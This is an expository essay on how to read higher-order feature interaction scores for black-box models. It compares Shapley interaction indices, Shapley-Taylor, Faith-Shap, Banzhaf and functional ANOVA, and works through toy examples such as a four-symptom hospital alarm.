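# What higher-order feature interactions in black-box models mean to a human reader

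## What an interaction score is and what it would take to give it a meaning

An interaction score is a number that describes the joint effect of several inputs on a predictive model's output, beyond the effect each has separately. Researchers compute these scores for black-box models, which are machine-learning models, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, whose inputs and outputs anyone can observe but whose workings nobody can follow by inspection. The scores are meant to help people such as doctors, loan officers and developers understand why the model gave a particular output in a particular case.

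Enouen and Liu, in *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability*, trace the statistical idea of interaction to Ronald Fisher's 1925 analysis of variance. This method for agricultural trials separates the effect of a fertiliser, for example, from the effect of a seed variety and from any effect specific to their combination. Experiments were costly, and experimenters often ignored combinations of three or more factors or assumed they had no effect. A trained model takes less effort to query, and current software returns scores for groups of any size. Readers therefore have to decide how to interpret a single number attached to four or five inputs, a problem early statisticians seldom faced.

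### What a single-feature score hides

The most widely used explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, give one number to each input feature. This is unproblematic for a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the features. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) gives the contribution of a feature in such a model as its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and a reference value. The contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference prediction. Each contribution stays the same whatever values the other features take, so a reader can say "this feature raised the output by so much" without mentioning the others.

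Few models of interest are linear. Butler and colleagues describe a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the weather. If the model's sensitivity to wind depends on the temperature, the contributions of wind and temperature can't be separated. A method such as SHAP will still produce a number for each, but a reader can't tell from those numbers that the effect of wind depends on temperature.

*What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, by the developers of the interaction-scoring library shapiq, compares two similar houses near the Californian coast, one close to San Francisco at $454,000 and one far from any major city at $210,000. Longitude and latitude each receive a positive score for the San Francisco house. When the software also scores pairs, latitude contributes almost nothing by itself, and its earlier positive score came from its combination with longitude.

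In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) measured the effect of each feature alone and in combination with the others on eight tabular datasets, and labelled the features accordingly. Of the pairs of features with nearly identical SHAP values, 45 to 57 per cent received different labels. The labels depend on thresholds that Oh chose, so these percentages don't count mistaken explanations, but they do indicate how much a single score can leave out. In a model of medical insurance costs, for instance, smoking had a large effect on its own and a further interaction effect that changed sign at a body-mass index of 30.

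### Features, masking and the value function

To find out what features do together, we need the model's output for inputs in which only some of them are present. A feature here is any unit of input that can be masked, such as a table column, a word, a sentence or an image patch. Most models don't accept inputs with missing features, so masking a feature means replacing its value with a stand-in, called the baseline, that simulates its absence.

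*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to replace the value of a removed feature. The first is to insert a fixed value, such as a blank token or an average temperature. The second is to average the model's output over values from the whole dataset (marginal masking), which may create combinations that never occur, such as a child with an adult's blood pressure. The third is to average only over values that occur with those of the remaining features (conditional masking). The choice affects the scores, sometimes decisively.

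Any choice of baseline gives a value function, v(S), which is the model's output when only the features in the set S keep their real values and the rest are masked. When every feature is masked, the output is v(∅), and when none is masked, it is the actual prediction. The interaction scores discussed here depend only on v, so two networks with the same value function receive the same scores even if they compute their outputs differently.

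### "Not good": the joint effect and the interaction

*Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) gives "not good" as a simple example of two words that interact. Suppose a model rates the sentiment of a phrase, with positive numbers for praise. It outputs 0 with both words masked, −1 with only "not" visible, +2 with only "good" visible, and −2 with both visible.

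The joint effect is the whole change in output when both words return, which is −2 − 0 = −2. The interaction is the part of that change that the separate effects do not explain. Separately, "not" contributes −1 and "good" contributes +2, so the change would be +1 if the words did not affect each other. The actual change is −2, which is 3 lower, so the interaction is −3.

The −3 is also the difference between the effect of "good" after "not" and its effect on its own. On its own, "good" raises the output by 2. After "not", it lowers the output by 1, from −1 to −2. The effect of "not" also changes by −3, since it lowers the output by 1 on its own and by 4 next to "good".

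The example also shows what a single-feature score loses. The Shapley value, the game theory rule that SHAP is based on, divides an interaction equally among its members. Each word gets half of the −3, so "not" receives −2.5 and "good" receives +0.5. A second model in which "not" always subtracts 2.5 and "good" always adds 0.5 would yield the same two scores with no interaction. The first model's output for "good" alone is +2 and the second's is +0.5, but a reader who has only the two Shapley scores cannot tell which model produced them.

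### Why readers take one number for the other

In ordinary English, either −2 or −3 could describe what "not" and "good" do together. The two quantities can even differ in sign. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, discuss the words "bad" and "awful" in a hostile review. Suppose each word alone takes the output to −2 and the pair takes it to −3. The joint effect is −3, negative as one would expect, but the interaction is +1 because the second word lowers the output by only 1 instead of 2. A display that marks the pair as positive is arithmetically correct but will mislead almost anyone.

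Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu conclude that departure from additivity is useful for detecting interactions but can't be interpreted as an attribution. Their method, ArchAttribute, therefore reports the joint effect, which is the output with the group restored minus the output at the baseline. *H-Sets* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, still uses ArchAttribute for comparison. Reporting the joint effect fixes the sign problem, but the joint effect alone doesn't show whether the words interact. The additive model described above, with its −2.5 and +0.5, also has a joint effect of −2. Some papers on "interaction attribution" report the joint effect and others report departure from additivity, so readers need to check the formula before interpreting a score.

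Training in statistics does not reliably protect against the confusion. Rosnow and Rosenthal (1995), in *Some Things You Learn Aren't So*, report a survey of 551 active psychological researchers, about a third of whom gave a wrong answer on how to understand an interaction. They also found that many textbooks plot the average outcome in each experimental condition and call the plot "the interaction", although it shows all the effects at once. The full title of Rosnow and Rosenthal (1991), which begins *If you're Looking at the Cell Means*, makes the same point, except when the separate effects are all zero. The survey was about experiments, not explanations of models, so it applies here only by analogy. But it tested trained researchers on the ordinary statistical concept, and interactions among four features are unlikely to be easier to understand.

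An example from the 1995 article shows that the opposite mistake is also possible. Female patients improve by 2 points on average with a female therapist and by 0 with a male one, while male patients score −1 with either. Rosnow and Rosenthal subtract the average effects of the patient's sex and the therapist's sex, which leaves +0.5 for same-sex pairs and −0.5 for mixed pairs. Male patients with male therapists therefore have a leftover of +0.5, even though their actual outcome of −1 is tied for the worst of the four. *Understanding Data When Interactions Are Present or Hypothesized*, published in the same journal as part of the dispute, objects that reading such leftovers by themselves can produce nonsensical conclusions. It describes the traditional alternative, which is to treat the outcomes as a difference between differences.

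The two camps' arithmetic is equally valid. The difference between differences is 2, four times the leftover of 0.5, because analysis of variance measures effects from the overall average rather than from an empty condition. An interaction should be reported with the lower-order effects subtracted to obtain it, because without them a reader could take +0.5 as good news for the male patient.

### Three features and more

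The number of features in an interacting group is its order, and "higher-order" means three or more. (Usage varies. In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the interacting group is always a pair, and the order is the number of other image patches left visible around it.) For a group of any order, the simplest score is the Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi; mathematicians know it as the Möbius coefficient:

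I(S) = sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T)

Here |S| is the number of features in S. The formula takes the output for every subset of the group, adds some and subtracts others, and the sign alternates with the size of the subset. For three features a, b and c it becomes:

I(abc) = v(abc) − v(ab) − v(ac) − v(bc) + v(a) + v(b) + v(c) − v(∅)

The output v(abc) is the sum of the starting level, three separate effects, three pairwise interactions and the three-way interaction. Subtracting v(ab) removes the interaction of a with b, but also their separate effects and the starting level. Subtracting v(ac) and v(bc) removes the other two pairwise interactions, but by then each separate effect has been subtracted twice, once too often. Adding v(a), v(b) and v(c) corrects this. The starting level has now been subtracted three times and added back three times, so the original copy remains.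 Subtracting v(∅) removes it and leaves only the three-way interaction.

The same eight terms can stand in another order:

I(abc) = {[v(abc) − v(bc)] − [v(ac) − v(c)]} − {[v(ab) − v(b)] − [v(a) − v(∅)]}

Each square bracket is the effect of adding a. Each curly bracket is how much b changes that effect, the first with c present and the second with c masked. The whole expression is how much c changes b's influence on the effect of a. A third-order score is thus a difference of differences of differences, and a fourth-order score takes one more difference.

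This can be far from a natural reading of a phrase, as adding the word "very" to the earlier example shows. The outputs are again invented.

| Words left in place | Output v | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| not | −1 | −1 |
| very | 0 | 0 |
| good | +2 | +2 |
| not, very | −1 | 0 |
| not, good | −2 | −3 |
| very, good | +3 | +1 |
| not, very, good | −1 | 0 |

The third-order dividend of "not very good" is 0, even though most people would say that the three words work together. "Not" changes the effect of "good" by −3 whether or not "very" is there, so the pairs already account for the output of the whole phrase. If the model had rated the phrase at −3, the dividend would have been −2.

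For every set of features, the dividends of all its subsets add up to the model's output for that set. Fumagalli and colleagues cite the proof that no other scores have this property. They add that the dividends are hard to interpret because there are 2^d of them for d features.

### The alarm example

Higher-order interactions are easier to understand in a toy model, such as a hospital alarm that outputs 1 if a patient has all four of fever, low blood pressure, a fast pulse and confusion, and 0 otherwise. In this example, the patient has all four symptoms and the baseline is a patient with none.

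The alarm outputs 0 if any of the four symptoms is masked, so every dividend of order one, two or three is a sum of zeros. In the fourth-order dividend, the only nonzero term is v(all four), which makes the dividend 1. The joint effect is also 1 because there are no smaller effects to subtract, so confusing the dividend with the joint effect does no harm in this special case. SHAP would give each symptom 0.25. A reader who took those scores as separate contributions would expect an output of 0.5 for a patient with two symptoms, but the alarm would output 0.

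Fever and low blood pressure interact in this model under the definition Tsang, Enouen and Liu use. By that definition, a group interacts if the model cannot be written as a sum of parts that each leave out one member of the group, and they note that every subgroup of an interacting group interacts too. Yet the dividend of the pair is 0, because the dividend compares outputs while pulse and confusion are masked, and the alarm then stays silent whatever happens to the other two. If pulse and confusion stay in place, the same four-term difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Shapley-type indices average over such contexts, so their values fall in between.

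### From a definition to a meaning

So far we have only defined an interaction score, which is a number computed from a value function. A semantic interpretation is a rule for turning that number into a statement about the model that a person could understand, use, and discover to be false. The uniqueness proof for the dividends establishes which numbers add up correctly, but not what we can conclude about the model from any one of them. Tsang, Enouen and Liu likewise separate finding the groups that interact from understanding how they interact. They take interpretability to be the "degree to which an observer can understand the causes of a prediction", but the formula for the score includes no observer.

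A sentence that explains what an interaction score means must name the comparison it relies on, be true of the model, and let a reader predict how the model will behave on a new case.

"Fever and low blood pressure interact" fails because it leaves out the comparison, and the score is 0 or 1 depending on the state of the other two symptoms. A sentence that passes includes both the baseline and the context: with the pulse and confusion symptoms present, and compared with a patient who has neither fever nor low blood pressure, adding both raises the output by 1 more than the sum of their separate effects.

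A sentence about the score must be true of the model, which rules out claims about the world. Enouen and Liu warn against drawing causal claims from an explanation of a model without causal assumptions, and nothing about the alarm shows that the four symptoms affect one another in the body. The test also rules out sentences that claim more than the score supports. A fourth-order dividend of 1 is not enough to establish that "the alarm sounds only when all four symptoms are present", because a model that outputs 1 for fever alone and 2 for all four symptoms has the same fourth-order dividend. The sentence is true in the alarm example because that dividend is 1 and the other fifteen are 0.

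Prediction is the hardest to satisfy. The statement "Together the words lower the output by 3 more than their separate effects would" is true of "not good" and names its comparison, but it doesn't help a reader predict how the model will rate "not great". "The word 'not' reverses the word after it" would help, but it would have to be tested on other phrases. Even for "not good" it is only roughly right, because "good" adds 2 alone and subtracts only 1 after "not".

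This test may be too strict for a patient who only wants to know about one decision. In a weaker version, the new case is the same input with a different set of features masked. A complete list of dividends passes this version perfectly, but for an input of twenty features the list has more than a million entries, and a person needs a sentence about a few of them.

Researchers have proposed four ways to give an interaction score a meaning, and a fifth group doubts that the score can support one. Fumagalli and colleagues, like the developers of shapiq, define the score by its formula, as a contribution of a group of features that its smaller subgroups do not explain. Enouen and Liu, in line with earlier work by Bordt and von Luxburg, treat an interaction as a curve or surface that one can read off the model, and the score for a single case as one point on it. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai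 Jiao Tong University treats an interaction as a logical pattern that the network itself uses, such as an AND over several words. Oh holds that a score identifies which features interact and how strongly, but that showing how they interact takes further measurements, because an AND and an OR can yield the same value. The sceptics follow a 1978 article by the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues argued 33 years later that many interactions are removable, meaning that they disappear when one expresses the same output on a different scale.

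## The view that a score means what its formula says

On the simplest of these views, an interaction score needs no meaning beyond its definition. The score is an average of differences between the model's outputs, and anyone who can run the model can recompute it. Likewise, once we know which gauges and days went into an annual rainfall figure, we fully understand what it means, though we may still ask whether it is the figure we need.

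Someone who reads a score only as the result of its formula claims nothing about the inside of the network, human concepts or the world, so they can't be wrong about them. Defenders of this view add that the formula isn't arbitrary, because it is the only one that meets a short list of reasonable requirements, known as axioms.

### Differences in context

The building block is the four-term difference from the "not good" example, with one addition. We now compute it while some set T of the other features, the context, keeps its real values:

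D(ab, T) = v(T with a and b) − v(T with a) − v(T with b) + v(T)

For a larger group S, D(S, T) has one term for each subset of S, with alternating signs. When the context T is empty, D(S, T) is the Harsanyi dividend. In the alarm example, D for fever and low blood pressure is 1 when the context contains both the fast pulse and confusion, and 0 in the other three contexts.

An interaction index reduces these differences to one number, and three axioms limit how. Linearity requires the score for the sum of two models to be the sum of their scores. Symmetry requires scores not to depend on the features' names or order. If a feature adds the same amount in every context, the dummy axiom requires its score to be that amount and the score of every larger group containing it to be zero.

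Grabisch and Roubens (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, extended these axioms from single players in a cooperative game to groups of players. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2023) note in *SHAP-IQ* that every index that satisfies all three is a weighted sum of the differences D(S, T), where the weight of a context depends only on its size and the size of the group. This is the best argument for the view, because anyone who accepts the three axioms only has to decide how much contexts of each size should count.

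### The Shapley interaction index and SHAP interaction values

Grabisch and Roubens decided it with a further axiom, the recursive axiom. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, state it for a pair: the score must equal the Shapley value of one feature when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. The only index that satisfies all four axioms is the Shapley interaction index, or SII:

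SII(S) = sum over contexts T of [t! (d − t − s)! / (d − s + 1)!] · D(S, T)

Here d is the number of features, s is the number in the group and t is the number in the context. The factorials give every context size the same total weight. In the alarm example, the context for a pair of symptoms can contain none, one or both of the other two symptoms, so each size gets a third of the weight. D is 1 only when both of the other symptoms are present, so the pair scores 1/3.

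*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) proves an equivalent description that needs no factorials. Suppose each feature outside the group keeps its real value with probability p. The SII is then the expected value of D, averaged over p from 0 to 1. In the alarm example, the other two symptoms are both present with probability p², and the average of p² is again 1/3.

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) introduced the best-known software version, SHAP interaction values for models built from decision trees, in *Explainable AI for Trees*. They interpret a pair's score the way the recursive axiom suggests, as the change in one feature's SHAP value when the other feature is present instead of absent. If every patient is confused, the alarm depends on the other three symptoms, and fever has a SHAP value of 1/3. If no patient is confused, the alarm never sounds and fever has a SHAP value of 0, so the difference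 is 1/3, as expected.

In the software's output, however, Lundberg and colleagues arrange the scores in a square table and split each pair's score equally between two cells. The cell for fever with confusion and the cell for confusion with fever each contain 1/6, so their reading is correct only for the sum of the two. Someone who applies it to a single cell will underestimate the change by half.

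Interpreting scores by their formula can produce useful statements. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model on 14,407 participants in an American health survey to estimate the risk of death over twenty years. A systolic blood pressure of 180 raised the model's output by 0.2 to 0.6 on a logarithmic scale of risk, depending on the person. The interaction with age accounted for most of that spread, because high blood pressure added more to the estimated risk of younger people. That statement makes an explicit comparison between ages and helps a reader predict the output for a new patient. But establishing it required a plot of many people's scores, rather than any single score.

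### Three ways to make the scores add up

The SII lacks efficiency, a property that made SHAP popular. Efficiency means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and its baseline. In the alarm example that difference is 1, but the four single symptoms have an SII of 1/4 each and the six pairs add another 2, for a total of 3. Dhamdhere and colleagues call the interaction scores inflated and show that for a model that multiplies n features together, the pair scores add up to n/2, although the output rises only from 0 to 1.

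A defender of the SII can answer that nobody should add these numbers. Each is an average difference, not a share of the output, and averages over overlapping sets of cases need not add up to any particular total. But most users want shares, and researchers have proposed three indices that provide them. In all three, the user sets a maximum order, and the scores up to that order must add up to the change in output.

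The most direct remedy is to keep the SII for the largest groups and correct the scores of smaller ones. At order two, a single feature's score becomes its SHAP value minus half of each pair score that includes it. Lundberg and colleagues already define their main effects this way. Bordt and von Luxburg extended the correction to any order in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) and called the results n-Shapley values, which others call k-SII. At order one these are ordinary SHAP values, and when the order equals the number of features they are the Harsanyi dividends. (Bordt and von Luxburg also use them to recover the parts of additive models, which belongs to the view that an interaction is a curve or surface.) *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) adopts them because single values can't express synergy or redundancy among several features.

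Dhamdhere and colleagues replaced the recursive axiom instead. Their Shapley-Taylor index satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency, together with an axiom they call interaction distribution. This last axiom applies to models in which a group of features has an effect only when all its members are present. In such a model, a smaller group inside it must score zero, unless the smaller group is of the maximum order. Groups below the maximum order k therefore receive their dividends, and groups of exactly k features absorb everything of higher order:

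ST(S) = (k/d) · sum over contexts T of D(S, T) / C(d − 1, t), for groups of k features

C(d − 1, t) is the number of ways to choose t features out of d − 1. We can also get the score by restoring the features one at a time in random order, computing D just before the first member of the group is restored, and averaging over all orderings. In the alarm example, a pair contributes only if its two symptoms are restored last. This happens in one ordering out of six, so each pair scores 1/6.

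Dhamdhere and colleagues show why they prefer their index, Shapley-Taylor, with a model in which each of three features adds 1 and all three together add a further c. Shapley-Taylor gives each feature 1 and each pair c/3. The corrected SII gives each pair c/2 and each feature 1 − c/6. (Dhamdhere and colleagues print 1 − c/3, which doesn't follow from their definition.) If c is greater than 6, the corrected SII gives each single feature a negative score, although each raises the output in every context.

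The third index treats the scores as an approximation of the model. *Faith-Shap* (2022) chooses scores for single features and small groups so that their sums come as close as possible to the model's outputs across all combinations of masked features. The sums must match the outputs exactly when all features are present and when none are, and a fixed weighting determines how much the other errors count. *Faith-Shap* proves that only one index of this kind satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency, and it describes the recursive and interaction distribution axioms as less intuitive. When only single features are scored, the scores are the SHAP values.

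### The alarm at order two

With the order limited to two, no index can show that the alarm requires four symptoms. Each has to express this fourth-order effect through scores for single symptoms and pairs. The corrected SII gives a pair 1/3 and a single symptom 1/4 − 3 × 1/6 = −1/4. Shapley-Taylor gives a pair 1/6 and a single symptom 0, because one symptom alone never sets off the alarm.

Faith-Shap takes a little more work. By symmetry, all single symptoms have the same score a and all pairs have the same score b. The approximation gives a for one symptom, 2a + b for two and 3a + 3b for three, and the true output is 0 in each case. The weights for these three cases, added up over all the combinations of that size, are in the ratio 4 : 3 : 4. We therefore have to minimise

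4a² + 3(2a + b)² + 4(3a + 3b)²

subject to 4a + 6b = 1, so that the output for all four symptoms is exact. The solution is a = −1/5 and b = 3/10.

| Index at order two | Each symptom | Each pair | Sum of all scores | Sums for one, two and three symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII | −1/4 | 1/3 | −1 + 2 = 1 | −1/4, −1/6, 1/4 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/6 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0, 1/6, 1/2 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/5 | 3/10 | −4/5 + 9/5 = 1 | −1/5, −1/10, 3/10 |
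| The alarm itself | | | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

All three sets of scores sum to 1, as efficiency requires, but a reader who saw them without the formulas would draw false conclusions. A positive score for every pair suggests that fever and low blood pressure affect the alarm on their own, but the alarm stays silent without the other two symptoms. A score of −1/4 for fever suggests that fever can suppress the alarm, but no symptom does that.

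The negative scores come from limiting the order to pairs. The six pair scores have to bring the total up to 1 when all four symptoms are present, but they also raise the total when only two or three are present, where it should be 0. Negative scores for the single symptoms bring it back down. The k-SII and Faith-Shap scores for fever therefore correct for the pair scores and don't measure any effect of fever.

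Fever's score of −1/4 is a counterexample to the claim that every score is an average of counterfactual differences. Adding fever has an effect of 0 in seven contexts and 1 in the eighth, so no average of these effects can be negative. The claim does hold for pair scores in all three indices and for single-feature scores in Shapley-Taylor. For single features in k-SII and Faith-Shap, the formula is still a weighted sum of differences, but some of the weights are negative. Fumagalli and colleagues also note that Faith-Shap has no known simple formula of this type for groups below the maximum order. A defender can still interpret −1/4 by its formula, but the formula describes an adjustment rather than an average effect of fever.

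### Complements and substitutes

Economists call two goods complements if they are worth more together than separately, like a left and a right shoe, and substitutes if having one makes the other less useful. Researchers commonly read a positive pair score as a sign of complements (synergy) and a negative one as a sign of substitutes (redundancy). Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) still read scores on molecules this way in *TN-SHAP-G*. This reading fits the alarm, where every symptom is useless without the others and every pair score is positive.

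Reading a positive interaction as a sign of complements goes wrong when the features lower the output. "Bad" and "awful" in the hostile review had an interaction of +1, although the second word was largely redundant. Dhamdhere and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of Boston house prices. For houses with below-average predicted prices, single features tended to have negative scores and pairs positive ones. They call such features substitutes and suggest that correlation between the features causes the pattern. An interaction with the same sign as the features' own effects therefore indicates complements, and one with the opposite sign indicates substitutes. Neither term fits "not good", where one word has a negative SHAP value and the other a positive one.

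Even specialists can easily mix up the terms. Dhamdhere and colleagues also looked for interactions in a hundred film reviews. In a sentence that praises "three excellent principal singers", they found a pair of words whose interaction had the opposite sign to the words' own effects. They call this complementarity, but on the next page they call the same pattern in house prices substitution.

The comparison of signs also depends on which single-feature scores the reader uses. In the k-SII results for the alarm, every symptom scores −1/4 and every pair scores +1/3. Because these signs are opposite, a reader who applied the rule would conclude that the four symptoms are substitutes, although they are perfect complements in this model. The rule gives the right answer with the SHAP values, which are +1/4 for each symptom.

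Two features can also be complements in one context and substitutes in another, which can make their average score zero. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 when at least two of three features are present. When the third feature is absent, the first two are complements and D is +1. When it is present, either of the others is enough, so they are substitutes and D is −1. The SII of every pair is 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues regard this as a failure, since a majority vote consists entirely of interaction, and their own index gives each pair 1/3. But 0 is the correct average if both contexts count equally, as long as it is not taken to mean that the features do not interact.

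Single-feature scores have the same problem, but pair scores can fix it. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to rules for scoring single features, describes a model that outputs 1 when only feature 1 is present or only features 2 and 3 are, and 0 otherwise. All three Shapley values are 0, because the cases in which each feature raises the output cancel those in which it lowers it. The SII, however, is +1 for the pair of features 2 and 3, and −1 for each pair that includes feature 1. Together with the corrected single-feature scores of 1, 0 and 0, these pair scores reproduce every output of the model, because it has no third-order interaction.

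### One index for each set of axioms

Appealing to axioms doesn't settle which index to use, because different sets of axioms lead to different indices. The SII is the only index that satisfies the axioms of Grabisch and Roubens, Shapley-Taylor is the only one that satisfies those of Dhamdhere and colleagues, and Faith-Shap is the only one that satisfies the axioms proposed with it. In 2023, Fumagalli and colleagues still described the definition of a unique Shapley interaction index as an open question.

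*High Dimensional Model Explanations* (Patel, Strobel and Zick, 2020) adds another candidate, the Banzhaf interaction index, which gives every context equal weight regardless of its size. Patel and colleagues prove that it is the only index that satisfies four axioms, three of which are not in the other lists. One of them requires scores to stay consistent when two features merge into one. For example, a program that prepares text for a model may treat "isn't" as one unit or split it into "is" and "n't". Patel and colleagues argue that the influence of the two parts should add up to that of the whole. Shapley values don't meet this requirement. The Banzhaf index does, but it doesn't satisfy efficiency.

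Patel and colleagues also criticise Shapley-Taylor for failing an axiom they call monotonicity, which requires a group's score to grow if its differences D grow. For a model that multiplies three features and a constant c, with the maximum order set to three, Shapley-Taylor gives the first two features a pair score of 0 however large c becomes. The Banzhaf index gives them c/2 (Patel and colleagues print c, but their formula yields half that). Dhamdhere and colleagues designed Shapley-Taylor to give 0 here so that a third-order effect would not appear in a pair's score. Both groups are right about what their index does, but a user cannot determine from either set of axioms which behaviour to prefer.

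A defender of the view can reply that these indices measure different things, much as the mean and the median do. For the alarm, a small table can show the difference by listing how much weight each index gives to contexts in which none, one or both of the other two symptoms are present.

| Index | None present | One present | Both present | Score of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividend | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
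| Shapley-Taylor | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Faith-Shap | 3/10 | 4/10 | 3/10 | 3/10 |
| SII and k-SII | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

D is 1 when both of the other symptoms are present and 0 otherwise, so the score of a pair is the weight in the "both present" column. The indices all use the same alarm outputs and differ only in how much weight they give that one context. If we raise the maximum order to four, k-SII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap also give the same scores: 1 for the group of four and 0 for everything else.

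Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take a similar position on methods that score single features. They argue that the question of which method is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers, and they want researchers to report the assumptions along with the scores. Methods also disagree outside toy models. In a comparison they cite of six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

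This reply answers the charge of contradiction but weakens the argument from axioms, which was supposed to show that a particular formula measures the interaction. The axioms now show only that a user who wants certain properties must choose certain weights. A doctor might ask what difference fever and low blood pressure make to a patient who is confused and has a fast pulse. The answer is D for that context, which is 1, and none of the averages is a better answer. With twenty features, each pair has 262,144 contexts, which makes some summary unavoidable even though the doctor's question doesn't call for one.

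People may find some of the properties natural. Lundberg and colleagues asked 33 people to divide a "sickness score" among fever, cough and headache for four simple models, including an AND and an OR. Their consensus matched the Shapley values in all twelve cases. This result supports the way SHAP divides credit among single features. The participants did not score pairs, so a user can't rely on the study to choose between 1/6 and 1/3.

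### Two readings of one phrase

Recent work is making the scores easier to compute, which makes the choice of index more pressing. A user who can compute several indices has to choose between them by what they mean. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) derives formulas for both families within a single method. Heidari and Rabusseau train a compact substitute for the value function and compute scores from it. On molecules, as few as 50 runs of the original model were enough to produce single-feature scores with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the exact Shapley values.

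Words are a poor guide to that choice, because the same description can fit two different calculations. In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) ask how much one feature influences the score of another, which sounds exactly like Lundberg's reading of the SII. For the alarm, Lundberg's calculation makes confusion permanently present or absent and shares the output among the other three symptoms. Fever's score is 0 when confusion is absent and 1/3 when it is present, so the influence of confusion on fever is 1/3. Baniecki and colleagues instead take fever's score in the full model, 1/4, and divide it among the features responsible for it. That score drops to 0 if any of the other three symptoms is missing, so each is responsible for a third of it, and the influence of confusion on fever is 1/12.

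Fever has the same influence on confusion, and the two influences add up to 1/6, the Shapley-Taylor score. Baniecki and colleagues prove that this holds for every pair in every model. The theorem gives Shapley-Taylor a verbal interpretation as good as Lundberg's for the SII. It also means that "the effect of confusion on the importance of fever" could be 1/3 or 1/12, depending on a detail of the calculation that the phrase leaves out.

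Baniecki and colleagues also object that symmetric scores can hide the direction of influence, because a single number for a pair of features gives only the total of their influences on each other's scores. These two influences are always equal with Shapley values, but they can differ with integrated gradients, a method that follows the model's slope from the baseline to the input. For example, when a model multiplies one feature by the square of another, integrated gradients attributes a third of the interaction to the squared feature's influence on the first feature's score, and two thirds to the first feature's influence on the squared feature's score.

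### The sentence the view permits

A reader who accepts this view may say that fever and low blood pressure together raise the alarm's output by an average of 1/3 more than the sum of their separate effects. The baseline is a patient with no symptoms, and the average covers cases in which none, one or both of fast pulse and confusion are present, with equal weight for each number of symptoms. This description is true of the model and specifies the comparison. With Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap, the weights and the result would be different, and the reader would have to state them.

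The reader may not say that the pair contributes a third of the alarm, since there are six such pairs and together they would contribute twice the alarm. The reader also may not say that fever by itself lowers the output by 1/4, only that −1/4 is what remains after subtracting half the sum of fever's three pair scores (1/2) from its SHAP value (1/4).

A reader can't use the sentence to predict the model's output. Calculating the output for three symptoms from the k-SII scores gives 1/4, but the true output is 0. The reader couldn't detect this error from the scores, because a model that did output −1/4 for one symptom, −1/6 for two, 1/4 for three and 1 for four would have exactly the same scores at order two. Faith-Shap minimises such errors under its own weighting but still gives 3/10 for three symptoms. The reader can rebuild the alarm from its scores only at order four, and then needs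 only the definition. The group of four scores 1, and the other fourteen groups and single symptoms score 0.

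## The view that an interaction is a curve or surface to be read off the model

One patient's scores could not tell us what the alarm does for a patient with three symptoms. Statisticians who work with additive models would not expect them to, because they regard an interaction as a function rather than a number. The function gives what each combination of the interacting features' values adds to the output. For two features, we can plot it as a surface, and a patient's score is the height of the surface at that patient's values.

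Lundberg and colleagues' finding about blood pressure and age fits this view, since it required a plot of many people's scores. The interaction would be the shape in the plot, and each person's score would be one sample from that shape.

### Models made of curves

The idea comes from a type of model that people can read directly. The generalized additive model (GAM), which Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani described in a 1990 book, adds a constant and one curve for each feature:

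F(x) = f∅ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Each curve can take any shape, but its height depends on only one feature. Later versions add surfaces for selected pairs of features, which software displays as heatmaps. A GAM of order n may contain functions of up to n features. These functions are the model's components.

In *INSTASHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) fitted such models to hourly demand for hired bicycles. With only one curve per feature, the normalised squared error was 17.4 per cent. Adding some low-order interactions reduced it to 6.23 per cent, slightly below a neural network's 6.59 per cent. One important component combines the hour with whether the day is a working day. Because the second feature has only two values, this "surface" is two curves over the day, which a reader can compare at any hour.

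### Functional ANOVA

A black box doesn't come with curves, but functional ANOVA can derive them from any model, relative to a distribution of inputs. Fumagalli and colleagues construct the components from the smallest upwards:

1. The constant f∅ is the average output over the distribution.
2. The curve f₁(x₁) is the average output with the first feature held at x₁, minus the constant.
3. The surface f₁₂(x₁, x₂) is the average output with both features held fixed, minus their two curves and the constant.
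4. For any larger group S, hold all its features fixed, average over the rest, and subtract the components of every smaller group inside S.

This is the same inclusion and exclusion that produces the Harsanyi dividend, except that the input can vary. Fumagalli and colleagues therefore find that a group's dividend for a given input is exactly the group's component evaluated at that input.

The component contains more information than the score. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that both average 0. Both curves are flat, and the surface is x₁ · x₂. At the input (2, 3) the interaction score is 6, but a reader who sees only the 6 can't tell that the score would become −6 if the first feature changed sign, or that (−2, −3) also scores 6.

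If the features are independent, every component averages to zero over each of its features, and no two components are correlated. The variance of the output is then the sum of the components' variances. Each component's variance measures the size of its surface across the whole population, whereas a dividend measures the size of an interaction for one case.

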